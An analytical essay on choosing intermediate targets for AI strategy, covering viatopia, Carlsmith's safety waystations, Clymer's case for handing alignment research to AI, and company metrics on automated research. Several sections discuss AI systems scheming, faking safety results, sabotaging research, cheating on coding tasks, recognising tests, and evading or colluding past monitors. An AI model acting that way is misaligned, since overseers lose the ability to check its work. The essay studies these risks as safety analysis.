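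The premise is more plausible for harms that have no present victims. A government might cure a disease faster by giving one company permanent control over medical AI. The patients are alive now, but the people who would regret the arrangement may not yet exist, so a planner who responds to urgent evils may overlook the harm to them. But Popper favored working piecemeal because people can undo small mistakes. A step that nobody can undo is not piecemeal in his sense, however small it looks, and he would presumably have opposed it. On that reading, the two approaches agree about the most important cases, and MacAskill's criticism applies mainly to people who adopt the slogan without Popper's reason for it.

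### Whether anyone needs to know the highest peak

The remaining premise is that people can recognise a good intermediate position without knowing the destination. Political philosophers have debated a version of this premise about justice. Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that a theory of the perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between two real ones. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare the heights of two other mountains. Asking which option most resembles the ideal doesn't help either, because a person who likes red wine best may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

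In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), a defence of Rawls, A. John Simmons replied that if the long-term goal is to stand on the highest peak, it matters only so much which of two lower peaks is higher, because one of them may not be on the route to it. People need to know the goal to judge whether a step leads toward it. A reform that makes a society a little fairer now could make a much fairer one unreachable.

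Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), thought both sides had described part of the problem. If justice rises steadily towards one summit, people can keep climbing without knowing where the summit is. If the landscape is so rugged that neighbouring societies differ wildly in how just they are, knowing the summit's location hardly helps, since nothing on the way gives a reliable clue. An ideal is a useful guide only between these extremes, where it creates what Gaus calls "the Choice". People may have to give up an improvement they can see nearby to head for a distant ideal they understand much less well, because they know most about societies similar to their own. Gaus calls the ideal tyrannical because pursuing it tends to require this sacrifice again and again.

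Sen's objection about resemblance doesn't apply to viatopia, because MacAskill defines it by where it leads, not by how much it looks like the best society. Simmons's point is a more serious challenge, since "on track" is a claim about a route. MacAskill can answer that some positions give access to many peaks, so people can value the position before they know which peak is highest. Gaus would then ask what people would sacrifice by going there instead of taking the nearby improvement.

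Whether a waystation is better than committing to an ideal now depends on how likely people are to choose correctly after reflection and how likely the process is to end early. In an invented example, a society has three options. It can carry out a well-understood reform that is certainly worth 5 points. It can commit now to one of two distant ideals, one worth 10 points and the other 1, without knowing which is which, for an average of 5.5. Or it can go to a waystation and study the question before choosing. If people who have reflected choose correctly 80% of the time, the waystation is worth 8.2 points on average, provided the process isn't cut short. But a coup or a catastrophe might end it early and leave nothing, so the waystation is better than committing now only if the chance of such an event is below about 33%. If people choose correctly only 60% of the time, the limit falls to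 about 14%.

MacAskill's comparisons with hikers and teenagers make the premise look easier to satisfy than it is, because many people have already been hikers and teenagers. Parents know that education keeps careers open because they have seen what happened to people with and without it. There is no such record to support the list in "Viatopia". Some items on the list are also less neutral than "whatever futures people are aiming for" suggests. A community that wants to live simply may have no use for great technological capability. MacAskill says that some religious believers would see reflection on their values as a threat to their faith, and might use future technology to shield themselves from other views.

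### How near is "near-best"

Wiblin asked whether the concept was slightly vacuous, since people should obviously try to reach a state from which a good future is likely. MacAskill accepted that it is a framework for organising thought and not a very substantive claim, but denied that it was trivial. Someone who believed in a particular utopia might build a superintelligence that pursued one moral theory and hand the world over to it, which would be a serious mistake from a viatopian point of view.

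A footnote to the newsletter version of Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". This is an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign today. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so someone who cares how a future comes about can deny that one imposed by even a benevolent dictator is near-best.

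For moral views that don't put numbers on value, the footnote instead defines a viatopia as a state with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. MacAskill expects such changes to be minor, but the two definitions can give completely different answers. In the table, the best feasible outcome is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and "near-best" means at least 90% as good as the best, the figure MacAskill gave Wiblin.

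| Society's prospects | Expected value | Viatopia by expected value? | Viatopia by probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to end up worth 50 | 50 | Yes | No |
| Even chance of 100 or extinction | 50 | Yes | No |
| 99% chance of 90, 1% chance of a dystopia worth −5,000 | 39.1 | No | Yes, if 1% is "very low" |

The society in the first row is heading for a mediocre future and will never reach a near-best one. The one in the second row has a 50% chance of extinction, which doesn't fit "very low catastrophic risk". A planner who wants the ordinary meaning of "on track" should probably use the version with probabilities and give them numerical values.

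The benchmark is also sensitive to guesses about unlikely futures. Suppose one future is worth 100 and every other is worth at most 10. If the first has a 1 in 20,000 chance, it lies beyond the 99.99th percentile, so the best feasible outcome is worth 10 and a viatopia needs an expected value of 5. If its chance is 1 in 5,000, the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and a viatopia needs 50. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to tell the two cases apart. Like existential security, viatopia also fails the clarity test, because a clairvoyant who knows what will happen has no use for expected values.

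The word "best" is vague too. MacAskill describes three ways to reach a near-best future. In "easy eutopia", removing obvious evils such as poverty and dictatorship gets people most of the way, and he says viatopia would be uninteresting in that case because people would probably reach it anyway. In "convergence", most people with power come to hold the right moral view and act on it. In "compromise", a minority with the right view trades with everybody else. For instance, people who care mainly about Earth and the near future could keep them, while people who want as many happy lives as possible settle distant star systems, and both groups might get over 99% of what they want.

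He thinks compromise is the most promising option, but it doesn't always work. Two groups that want to fill the universe with happy lives but disagree about what happiness is have little to gain from trade unless some hybrid life is, by each group's standard, more than half as good as its ideal life. His biggest worry is extortion. Once people pay others to close cruel farms, for example, someone can demand money by threatening to open a worse one.

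Each route implies different milestones. A planner who expects convergence would invest in moral reflection, while one who expects compromise would invest in enforceable agreements and rules against threats. MacAskill's list includes both, which is sensible if nobody knows which route is right, but it gives no guidance for when money or time runs short. He told Wiblin that the open questions matter more than his current answers. The questions include how widely to distribute power, whether AI systems and future generations should have some of it, when to make the biggest decisions, and whether to make them by voting or through markets.

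### Goods that conflict

Some goods on the list conflict with each other. Technological capability creates new ways to cause a catastrophe, and keeping a wide variety of futures possible keeps some terrible ones possible too. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), which suggests delaying events that might force civilisation onto a single path, warns that some of its ideas may conflict with reducing existential risk.

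The sharpest conflict may be between keeping risk low and sharing power widely. MacAskill favours sharing power because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection. People who rise to absolute power also tend to be ruthless, and nobody argues with them once they have it. He concedes that many people who worry about existential risk prefer concentrated power, and that their view is "not an insane" one. If each of ten governments independently has a 1% chance each year of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 37%. With a single government that has the same annual risk, it is about 90%.

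These figures assume that one government would be no more dangerous than each of the ten, and leave out the risk that it becomes a permanent tyranny. Even so, a planner who wants both goods has to find a way to share power without also spreading the ability to destroy everything. States could, for instance, jointly control which AI systems anyone builds, without each having its own. That is much more specific than anything on the list, and it would be a milestone.

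Keeping options open conflicts more directly with having stable institutions, because the harder institutions are to overturn, the harder it is for people to choose different ones. The essay asks only for "sufficient" stability, but the stability needed to withstand a military coup may be far more than enough to block a large majority that has changed its mind.

### Destinations and processes

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, surveys proposals for a good world after AI has transformed the economy and society. It sorts them into five overlapping clusters and notes that some describe a destination, while others describe a "generator", a process that should produce good outcomes without specifying what they are.

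| Cluster | What it proposes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Rapid growth and better bargaining tools make cooperation pay better than conflict | Process |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities pursue their own ideals, and anybody can leave | Process |
| Waypoint futures | People keep options open and reflect before committing, as in viatopia and the long reflection | Process |
| Cosmic bargains | Humans accept a limited share of the universe from their AI successors | Destination |
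| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want on reflection | A process in Yudkowsky's version, which he meant only as a starting point |

According to the post, a destination vision succeeds only if people reach the state it specifies, while a process vision succeeds if people can keep correcting their course, even if the resulting world looks unfamiliar. Supporters of a destination vision may be willing to close off other options to get there, which supporters of a process vision regard as failure.

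In backcasting, a process target restricts the pathways but leaves the outcomes open. A dictator who builds a happy and prosperous society might satisfy someone who cares only about the outcome, but would fail to meet a process target that requires shared power throughout. A process can therefore have milestones even when its outcomes vary widely. Liberal pluralism, for example, needs someone to guarantee the right to leave before any community becomes strong enough to stop people leaving.

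A planner who specifies a process also needs to set conditions on how it starts, because otherwise it starts with the existing distribution of power. Under ideal conditions, trade in a market leads to a state where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but one person could own almost everything in such a state. The post raises the same problem with AI agents that bargain on people's behalf, since their bargains can be efficient without being fair.

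### Who keeps the options open

The post also points out that a rule against permanent rules would itself have to be permanent. In liberal pluralism, an authority has to enforce everyone's right to leave, and nobody can leave that authority. A waystation has the same problem, because the body that prevents people from making irreversible choices has already made one itself.

The post suggests as a partial answer that the framework only has to be hard to change without broad consent, like a constitution, and need not be permanent. MacAskill makes the same comparison. He admires the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, where by his account about 40 people debated for three months and agreed mostly on procedures, so they locked in a method for making later changes.

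The example only partly supports him. The Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and the delegates ruled out amending that clause any earlier. They also provided that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and that provision still holds. Amendments ordinarily need the approval of three quarters of the states, so today the 13 least populous states, with under 5% of the population, could block one. The delegates used an open-ended procedure to protect what they cared about most, and most of the people it affected had no vote. The founders of a waystation would have the same opportunity and might have far better means of enforcement. A planner could at least require that no clause be exempt from amendment and that people outside the founding group be able to start the amendment process.

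Nobody has said who would decide that the reflection is finished. The post suggests that this may take either godlike oversight or institutions that nobody yet knows how to build. It also describes a deeper problem, which it calls the central paradox. The long reflection is supposed to begin once existential risk is negligible, but making it negligible probably requires large, irreversible decisions about global government, settling space and deploying AI, which people were supposed to reflect on first. Ord's sequence of security and then reflection may therefore not be possible. Treaties that lapse unless members renew them would soften the problem, but each renewal would be a dangerous moment.

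Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised related doubts. One objected to the essay's "we" and argued that if people could have a productive discussion about where to go, they would have had it already, so the hope of consensus is itself utopian. The compromise route partly answers this, since it doesn't require people to agree about the good, but they would still have to agree on the rules of trade. Another reader suggested a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never settles on a final answer. This removes the question of when reflection ends, but it makes the intermediate state the final one. Planners would then have to defend permanent open-mindedness as the best way to live, when the original argument was that nobody knows what that is.

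The same reader wondered whether an aligned superintelligence would be far better suited than people to answer these questions. The post's author says that preference extrapolation differs from a waystation mainly in who does the thinking. Handing the work to an AI would save time but bring back the problem of checking the result, which Yudkowsky's proposal also faces.

### The missing route

The post's author complains that most positive visions lack a "theory of transition". These visions describe a stable world and skip the period in which AI is advancing quickly, institutions for cooperation don't yet exist, and several groups have a chance to seize power. The author calls this a personal observation, not a systematic count, but others share the impression. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud, who helped convene a workshop on the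 subject in July 2025, says there is "basically no plan or positive vision out there".

Backcasting from viatopia leaves a shorter path to describe than backcasting from a final end state, but a society with very low catastrophic risk, abundant wealth and sound collective deliberation is still far from the present one. MacAskill promised later essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill*, the page listing his articles, has twelve more from then until late April 2026. None has a title that marks it as a direct sequel, but several concern possible parts of a viatopia, including an international project to build artificial general intelligence, world government, and a global convention to govern very rapid AI progress.

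The steps that do follow mostly concern things to prevent or delay. *How to Make the Future Better* includes preventing autocracy after artificial general intelligence arrives. The post recommends speeding up tools that help people reason, forecast, negotiate and coordinate, because nearly every vision needs them. Few people would oppose either step in principle, and a planner could begin both before settling what "near-best" means. But neither step has a threshold for how good the tools must be before a government relies on them in deciding whether to let someone build a superintelligence, or for how much power one company or president may hold in the meantime.

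## Trustworthy AI researchers as a checkable target

It would be hard to check whether a whole society is on track for a near-best future. Some AI safety researchers propose ending the backcast earlier, when people can trust AI systems to take over the research that makes AI safe. Those systems would then work out how to reach an aligned superintelligence, or advise against building one. This target should be easier to test than a viatopia because it concerns particular systems doing a particular job.

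### Three security factors

In "Paths and waystations in AI safety", Carlsmith separates the "problem profile", how hard alignment turns out to be, from the "competence profile", the range of difficulties that civilisation could handle. Nobody controls the problem profile. For instance, ordinary training either does or doesn't tend to produce systems that scheme, pretending to cooperate while seeking power.

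Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that civilisation would succeed 90% of the time if it is easy and 20% if it is hard. The overall chance of success is 55%. Raising the 90% to 100% would add 5 points, while doubling the 20% would add 10. Carlsmith wants people to work where such gains are largest, rather than aim for safety under every possible problem profile. He warns that too much attention to "provably safe" systems could draw effort away from less ambitious methods that work.

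He thinks competence depends mainly on three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of AI development involves.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

In Carlsmith's simplified model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build and use safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows where both are, and capability restraint stops the frontier from leaving the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave coated in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see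 it, and the patience to wait until the way is clear.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to apply restraint to one system at a time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra, its most capable class of model, to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Experiments on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total for training experiments hardly changed.

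### The list of waystations

Carlsmith then lists intermediate states that a strategy could aim for. They can be sorted roughly by the security factor they strengthen most, though several would strengthen more than one.

| Security factor | Waystations |
|---|---|
| Capability restraint | A global pause; a ban on particular kinds of AI, such as autonomous general agents; a standoff in which states sabotage one another's projects; a powerful coalition that cares about safety; AI that helps states negotiate and monitor a pause |
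| Risk evaluation | Much better tests and forecasts of danger; much more insight into how AI systems work inside; a way to verify their safety properties formally |
| Safety progress | AI that does alignment research; enhanced human researchers; a narrow "scientist AI" that helps to create them |

"Enhanced human labour" could mean biological improvements or brain–computer interfaces. The most powerful version is whole brain emulation, in which a computer reproduces the processes in a person's brain that matter for thought. These copies could work quickly and in large numbers. The main reason to prefer them to AI is that they would start with human motives. Carlsmith understands MIRI's leadership to favour a global pause followed by enhanced human labour.

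Carlsmith says that a good waystation makes it clear why the path onward becomes much easier from there. A pause makes the path easier by providing time, but people still have to do the research. AI researchers could do it, given enough time. The two waystations therefore complement each other, and a planner who aims for only one may get stuck there.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith concentrates on what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP. But people might be able to build good AI researchers and still need their help with everything after that.

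This argument shows that the detour is possible whenever the direct route is, but not that it will end well. Carlsmith lists several ways it could fail even with an alignment MVP. Research at the level of top human experts might not be enough, however much of it is done, or developers might not give it enough time, staff or computing power. If AI researchers found the problem too hard for them, he thinks they could still produce evidence of that, which might persuade people to stop.

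An alignment MVP can work under human supervision, so reaching it doesn't mean people have handed over to AI. People can check a supervised AI researcher's work as it arrives. After a handover, they have to rely on the researcher itself, which is much harder to check.

### Passing the buck

AI safety researcher Josh Clymer argued in 2025 that people in his job should aim to make themselves obsolete. He says a developer has "passed the buck" to AI when AI agents do most of its AI research and development and human oversight has little bearing on safety. He expects the human role to shrink gradually, without a single moment of handover. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, the person who approves each release is still in charge on paper but couldn't tell if the agents were faking safety results. A company could therefore pass the buck without deciding to, so any check on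 the agents would have to come before they work at that scale.

Clymer still regards safe superintelligence as the ultimate goal, but he prefers to work on passing the buck because less capable systems are easier to evaluate and because he expects AI to do most of the work of keeping later systems safe. He thinks that even in only six months, AI researchers might do about five years' worth of research by working ten times as fast as people.

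That estimate depends on whether every part of research speeds up. If half of a project is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry, researchers who think ten times faster finish it in 55% of the usual time. Six months would then produce about eleven months of progress, and the years that human researchers have now would look more valuable. OpenAI says computing power is one of the limits on its own research and may limit it more as other bottlenecks shrink.

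Clymer describes three jobs that a developer might hand over to an AI system. The system could complete the whole task of creating a safe superintelligence, build a more capable successor and hand the task to that successor, or advise people on whether to trust it with either of the other two jobs.

Clymer's two conditions are that the AI agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires, and more trustworthy. Both are comparisons with continued human oversight, not absolute standards. He points out that human overseers can leak secrets, collude with a misaligned AI or make mistakes, so removing them could sometimes be the responsible choice.

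Comparing AI supervision with human supervision is reasonable for a developer who has to choose one of them, but it is too weak to define an end state. If each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of turning out dangerous, whoever supervises its training, the chance of at least one dangerous generation in ten is about 40%. AI supervisors only marginally better than people would satisfy Clymer's conditions, even though the sensible decision might be to stop. He says he isn't assessing the absolute level of risk. A planner has to set a limit on that risk, or compare passing the buck with a halt as well as with human oversight.

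The comparison also makes the clarity test harder to pass. A clairvoyant would know how the AI agents behaved during the job, but to judge whether they were safer than people, she would also need to know how people would have behaved in their place, which is hypothetical.

### What would justify it

Clymer expects the capability condition to be the easier one to check, and suggests methods that resemble hiring. Experts can interview the system, and staff can see how often they accept its suggestions in everyday work. To test whether it can handle long projects, a developer could remove all safety research from a certain period, such as 2024, from the training data and ask the system to rediscover the results. He expects developers to run only a few of these tests because they would be expensive.

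Clymer calls a system trustworthy if its behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in use, in every respect that matters for safety. A system that misbehaved as openly in tests as in use would meet this definition, so he also requires that the agents look safe. He gives four arguments that a developer could combine to support trust.

| Argument | What the developer would have to show | Where it is weak |
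|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The agents look at least as safe as people in tests that resemble the job, and they aren't faking | The job may contain years of work, which no affordable test resembles |
| Automatic control | The agents monitor one another, so several would have to misbehave at nearly the same time to do harm | Similar agents can predict one another, and more capable ones will eventually find a way out |
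| Exhausted research | Supervised AI has studied whether to hand over so thoroughly that more human effort would hardly change the answer | People must be able to recognise sabotage in the records |
| Incentives | The agents do better by behaving well, for example because they earn rewards for reporting others | The agents may not believe the promises, or may prefer to collude |

Clymer suggests addressing the difficulty in the first row by extending the tests step by step. Agents that start out safe would keep testing one another on harder tasks and repair any faults they found. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small nudge but could fall out after a large one. He doesn't claim to know whether AI systems behave like this. Whether errors correct themselves or accumulate is probably the most important unknown in his plan. If each step had a 2%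 chance of introducing a fault that nobody repaired, the chance of at least one such fault after 50 steps would be 64%.

For the argument from exhausted research, Clymer imagines people sampling the AI's records instead of reading them all. They could ask whether the AI had considered some objection, and it would point them to where it had. Sampling finds common faults well but often misses rare ones. If one document in a thousand contains sabotage, someone who reads 100 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding any, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Clymer would have AI monitors direct people to the most suspicious records, and would test the monitors by planting sabotage for them to find.

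### Objections to Clymer's plan

Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to give them good ones. Machine learning can train a system to solve problems when people can verify the solutions, but people often can't verify alignment arguments. He imagined that in 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had wanted an AI to say honestly whether the foundation's expectation of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. He asked what would make the AI wiser than its judges if the foundation could train it only on the foundation's own material and the judges always rewarded reassuring essays.

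Clymer answered with an example in which a developer trains an AI to simulate a careful researcher doing three months of work. Copies of that simulation build and check a simulation of six months of work, and so on up to decades. Each step is small, so he thinks the main danger is a simulation that behaves well only until somebody relies on it. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train a successful simulation of him without it becoming dangerous. Clymer accepted that this might happen by default, and said most of the problem to solve was preventing it in the early simulations.

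Another reader asked what developers should do when they catch an AI scheming. If they train the system until the detector stops flagging it, they may only have taught it to hide better. Someone else suggested using the detector to choose between training methods and never training on its signal directly. For example, suppose half of a developer's systems are schemers, and the detector flags 80% of schemers and no honest systems. If the developer discards every flagged system, about 17% of the remaining ones are schemers. If the developer instead trains each flagged system until it passes, and this teaches only concealment, the share stays at 50%.

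Discarding flagged systems works only if some of the developer's methods produce honest systems. If 99% of all systems were schemers, about 95% of those that passed would be schemers too. A developer who rejected many systems in a row would at least have a warning that its methods were at fault, but the warning would help only if someone acted on it.

Another objection was that several researchers with three months each cannot always do what one could do in six, because some steps must wait for others, and that a combination of safe parts is not necessarily safe. Clymer conceded that his example was probably far from the best method. He expects developers to instead train AI on tasks with checkable answers and then adjust it for tasks that are harder to check. This is more realistic, but it leaves Yudkowsky's question open, since good performance on the checkable tasks may not carry over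 to the harder-to-check ones.

Some critics pointed out that a system could fail without deception. One compared it to a kind, well-behaved musician put in charge of the economy, whose kindness is real but not enough for the new job. Another said the AI must also try hard on long, confusing tasks that nobody can easily check, and thought developers could probably establish that it does, though not trivially.

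Carlsmith offers a partial solution by dividing research according to how people evaluate it. In some work, they only have to check whether a number improves, such as an error rate. In what he calls normal science, they can test ideas with experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, they mostly have to judge whether an argument is right, and people have a poor record of agreeing about that. He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, and suggests using it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research.

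That suggests aiming for AI systems that people can trust with experimental safety research while people continue to judge the arguments. This target is smaller and easier to check. It wouldn't make human researchers obsolete, but Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker against it, because experiments can show that a researcher is wrong.

### An intern that met its target

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive described plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an intern-level research assistant. It defined a "research intern" as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take an expert days.

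The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. A system that finishes one task in ten with frequent help and one that finishes nine in ten unaided could both satisfy it. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These interventions don't contradict the claim, because an intern works under direction.

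An AI program judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The excluded tasks may well matter most here, since trust is needed where results are hard to judge.

OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* update reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

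OpenAI cautioned that part of the gain may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The article also reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. This suggests that AI started contributing ideas for making models more capable before it did so for making them safe. However, the evidence comes from interviews at one company, and researchers may misremember who thought of what.

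The working weeks OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment also rose by 77% from January to September, so by that measure the company was not close to handing this work over to AI.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic published its own measure in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

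IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic produced the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records from July 2026, including staff messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how the company carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and separate copies of Claude then assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Separate copies of one model are weaker protection than independent judges, because the copies may share blind spots.

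Even a perfectly accurate index would measure only how much work AI does, which helps show whether a company has, in Clymer's terms, passed the buck to AI. It wouldn't show how far anyone can trust the AI with that work, because it could reach 100% at a company whose agents were quietly sabotaging safety research.

Anthropic's monitoring figures may be more useful for that question. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those went to human reviewers. If the system flags one or two records in every thousand, as Business Today reports, the agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week, and human reviewers see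 at most one in a million.

Researchers also check the work of the agents they direct, but that check is getting thinner too. In October the average OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, according to Infobae. Someone who spent eight hours a day only checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Neither company has announced that it has passed the buck to AI, but the figures show how that could happen without an announcement.

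### Other evidence about AI researchers

The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6. It criticises a kind of survey evidence that companies often use, because METR's research has found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also argues that Anthropic overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The criticism of surveys is also relevant to an OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

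METR also estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. So a planner whose milestone was "AI can do a week's research unaided" could not have used this measure to tell whether a model had reached it.

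A long horizon would not show whether people could trust the system, either. Carlsmith points out that models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that AI research depends on, and get good evaluations by doing so. A system that cheats this way is unlikely to be reliable on safety questions that have no known answers to check its work against.

Evidence about how well AI does alignment research is thin. gentic.news' *Anthropic's Autonomous AI Researchers Ace Lab Test, Fail Production Transfer* (2026), an AI-generated summary of another outlet's report, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 far outperformed a human team on an alignment problem using small open models. The gains disappeared when Anthropic applied the methods to one of its own production models. If the summary is accurate, success did not carry over to the setting that mattered even in Carlsmith's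 easiest category, where the goal is to improve a number.

### Tests that tell people less

Clymer's definition of trustworthiness requires tests that represent real use, and these are getting harder to design. Researchers have reported that some recent models can recognise when they are being evaluated. A pass can then be almost uninformative, as in the earlier example of an alignment test. This matters even if the model isn't scheming, because it may take more care than usual during a test, as a person does when they know about an inspection.

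Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so overseers can also search that reasoning for signs of deception. This works only while the text is readable and reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Carlsmith lists how much developers must give up to keep AI reasoning legible among the unknown facts that determine how hard alignment is. If legible reasoning is much slower or less capable, competing developers will be tempted to abandon it. OpenAI says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace.

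The two problems make each other worse. A developer who suspects that a model recognises tests could look for evidence in its reasoning, but only if the reasoning is readable. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on the model's behaviour, which the model can adjust if it recognises a test. Neither company's announcement makes clear which of its models, if any, have both problems. OpenAI declared its research intern complete a day after acknowledging another incident of "misalignment", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

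### The six parts filled in

A planner could still specify the target much more fully than either company has. The entries below adapt Clymer's conditions and add an absolute limit on risk. The numbers are only examples.

| Part | A possible specification | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | AI agents can do safety research and build the next system, and they behave in use as they did in tests | Companies mostly report how much work agents do |
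| Threshold | As good as top human experts at every skill the job needs, with at most a 1% chance of serious sabotage during the whole job | Unaided success on 46% of two- to four-hour tasks at OpenAI; no published limit for sabotage |
| Scope | One named system, one defined job, one developer | Averages across many tasks and several models |
| Duration | Until the job ends or twelve months pass, and no longer than the next retraining | Not stated |
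| Evidence (weakest) | Rediscovery of withheld research, detection of planted sabotage, months of supervised work, and insight into the system's reasoning | Success rates, surveys and automatic monitoring |
| Judge | Assessors outside the company, with full access and nothing to gain from approval | The companies and their own AI models |

Evidence is a weaker part of the target than the judge, because even an ideal assessor would not know what evidence to ask for. At present the companies and their models assess themselves, but people know how to appoint independent assessors, as the smallpox campaign did. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in third-party evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor key measurements.

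For example, by the rule of three, a developer who wanted to demonstrate the 1% limit from experience alone would need about 300 completed jobs without sabotage, and each job might contain years of research. Planting sabotage to test the monitors takes less work. If the monitors caught all 300 planted cases, their miss rate would probably be below 1%, but only for the kinds of sabotage the testers had invented. A system more capable than the testers might invent others. The remaining evidence has to come from understanding why the system behaves as it does, so better transparency is a milestone for this target.

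Some other milestones have deadlines. A developer who wants to test whether an AI can rediscover a period's safety research has to remove that research from the data before training begins. Scheming detectors stay useful only if nobody trains models against them, so a developer has to keep some out of training from the start. Outside assessors need access before agents are doing most of the research, because after that the developer may no longer understand its own work well enough to explain it.

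The specification covers one developer, and Clymer's argument also considers only the risk from a developer's own systems. Trustworthy AI researchers at one company would still need time to finish their work while its rivals kept developing AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down and has called for mandatory safety rules. The time the AI researchers would need is another quantity that nobody has specified, and they might be the first to know it.

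## Conditions for ending a pause in AI development

If other developers paused to give trustworthy AI researchers the time they need to finish their work, somebody would have to decide when the pause could end. An exit condition is what must be true before it ends. It is an end state with the same six parts as any other, but officials or company directors may have to rule within months on whether it has been met. If nobody has written the condition down beforehand, they will settle it when the pressure to resume is strongest.

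Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have talked more about "pacing" than about pausing. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, and complains that nobody knows how it would work. A slowdown needs an exit condition as much as a pause does, because someone has to decide when developers may speed up again.

### Four kinds of condition

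Most proposed exit conditions belong to one of four kinds, or combine several:

- Elapsed time: a fixed period has passed.
- A technical state: something is true of the AI systems or their safeguards.
- Expert agreement: qualified people agree that it is safe to go on.
- Public consent: the public accepts going on.

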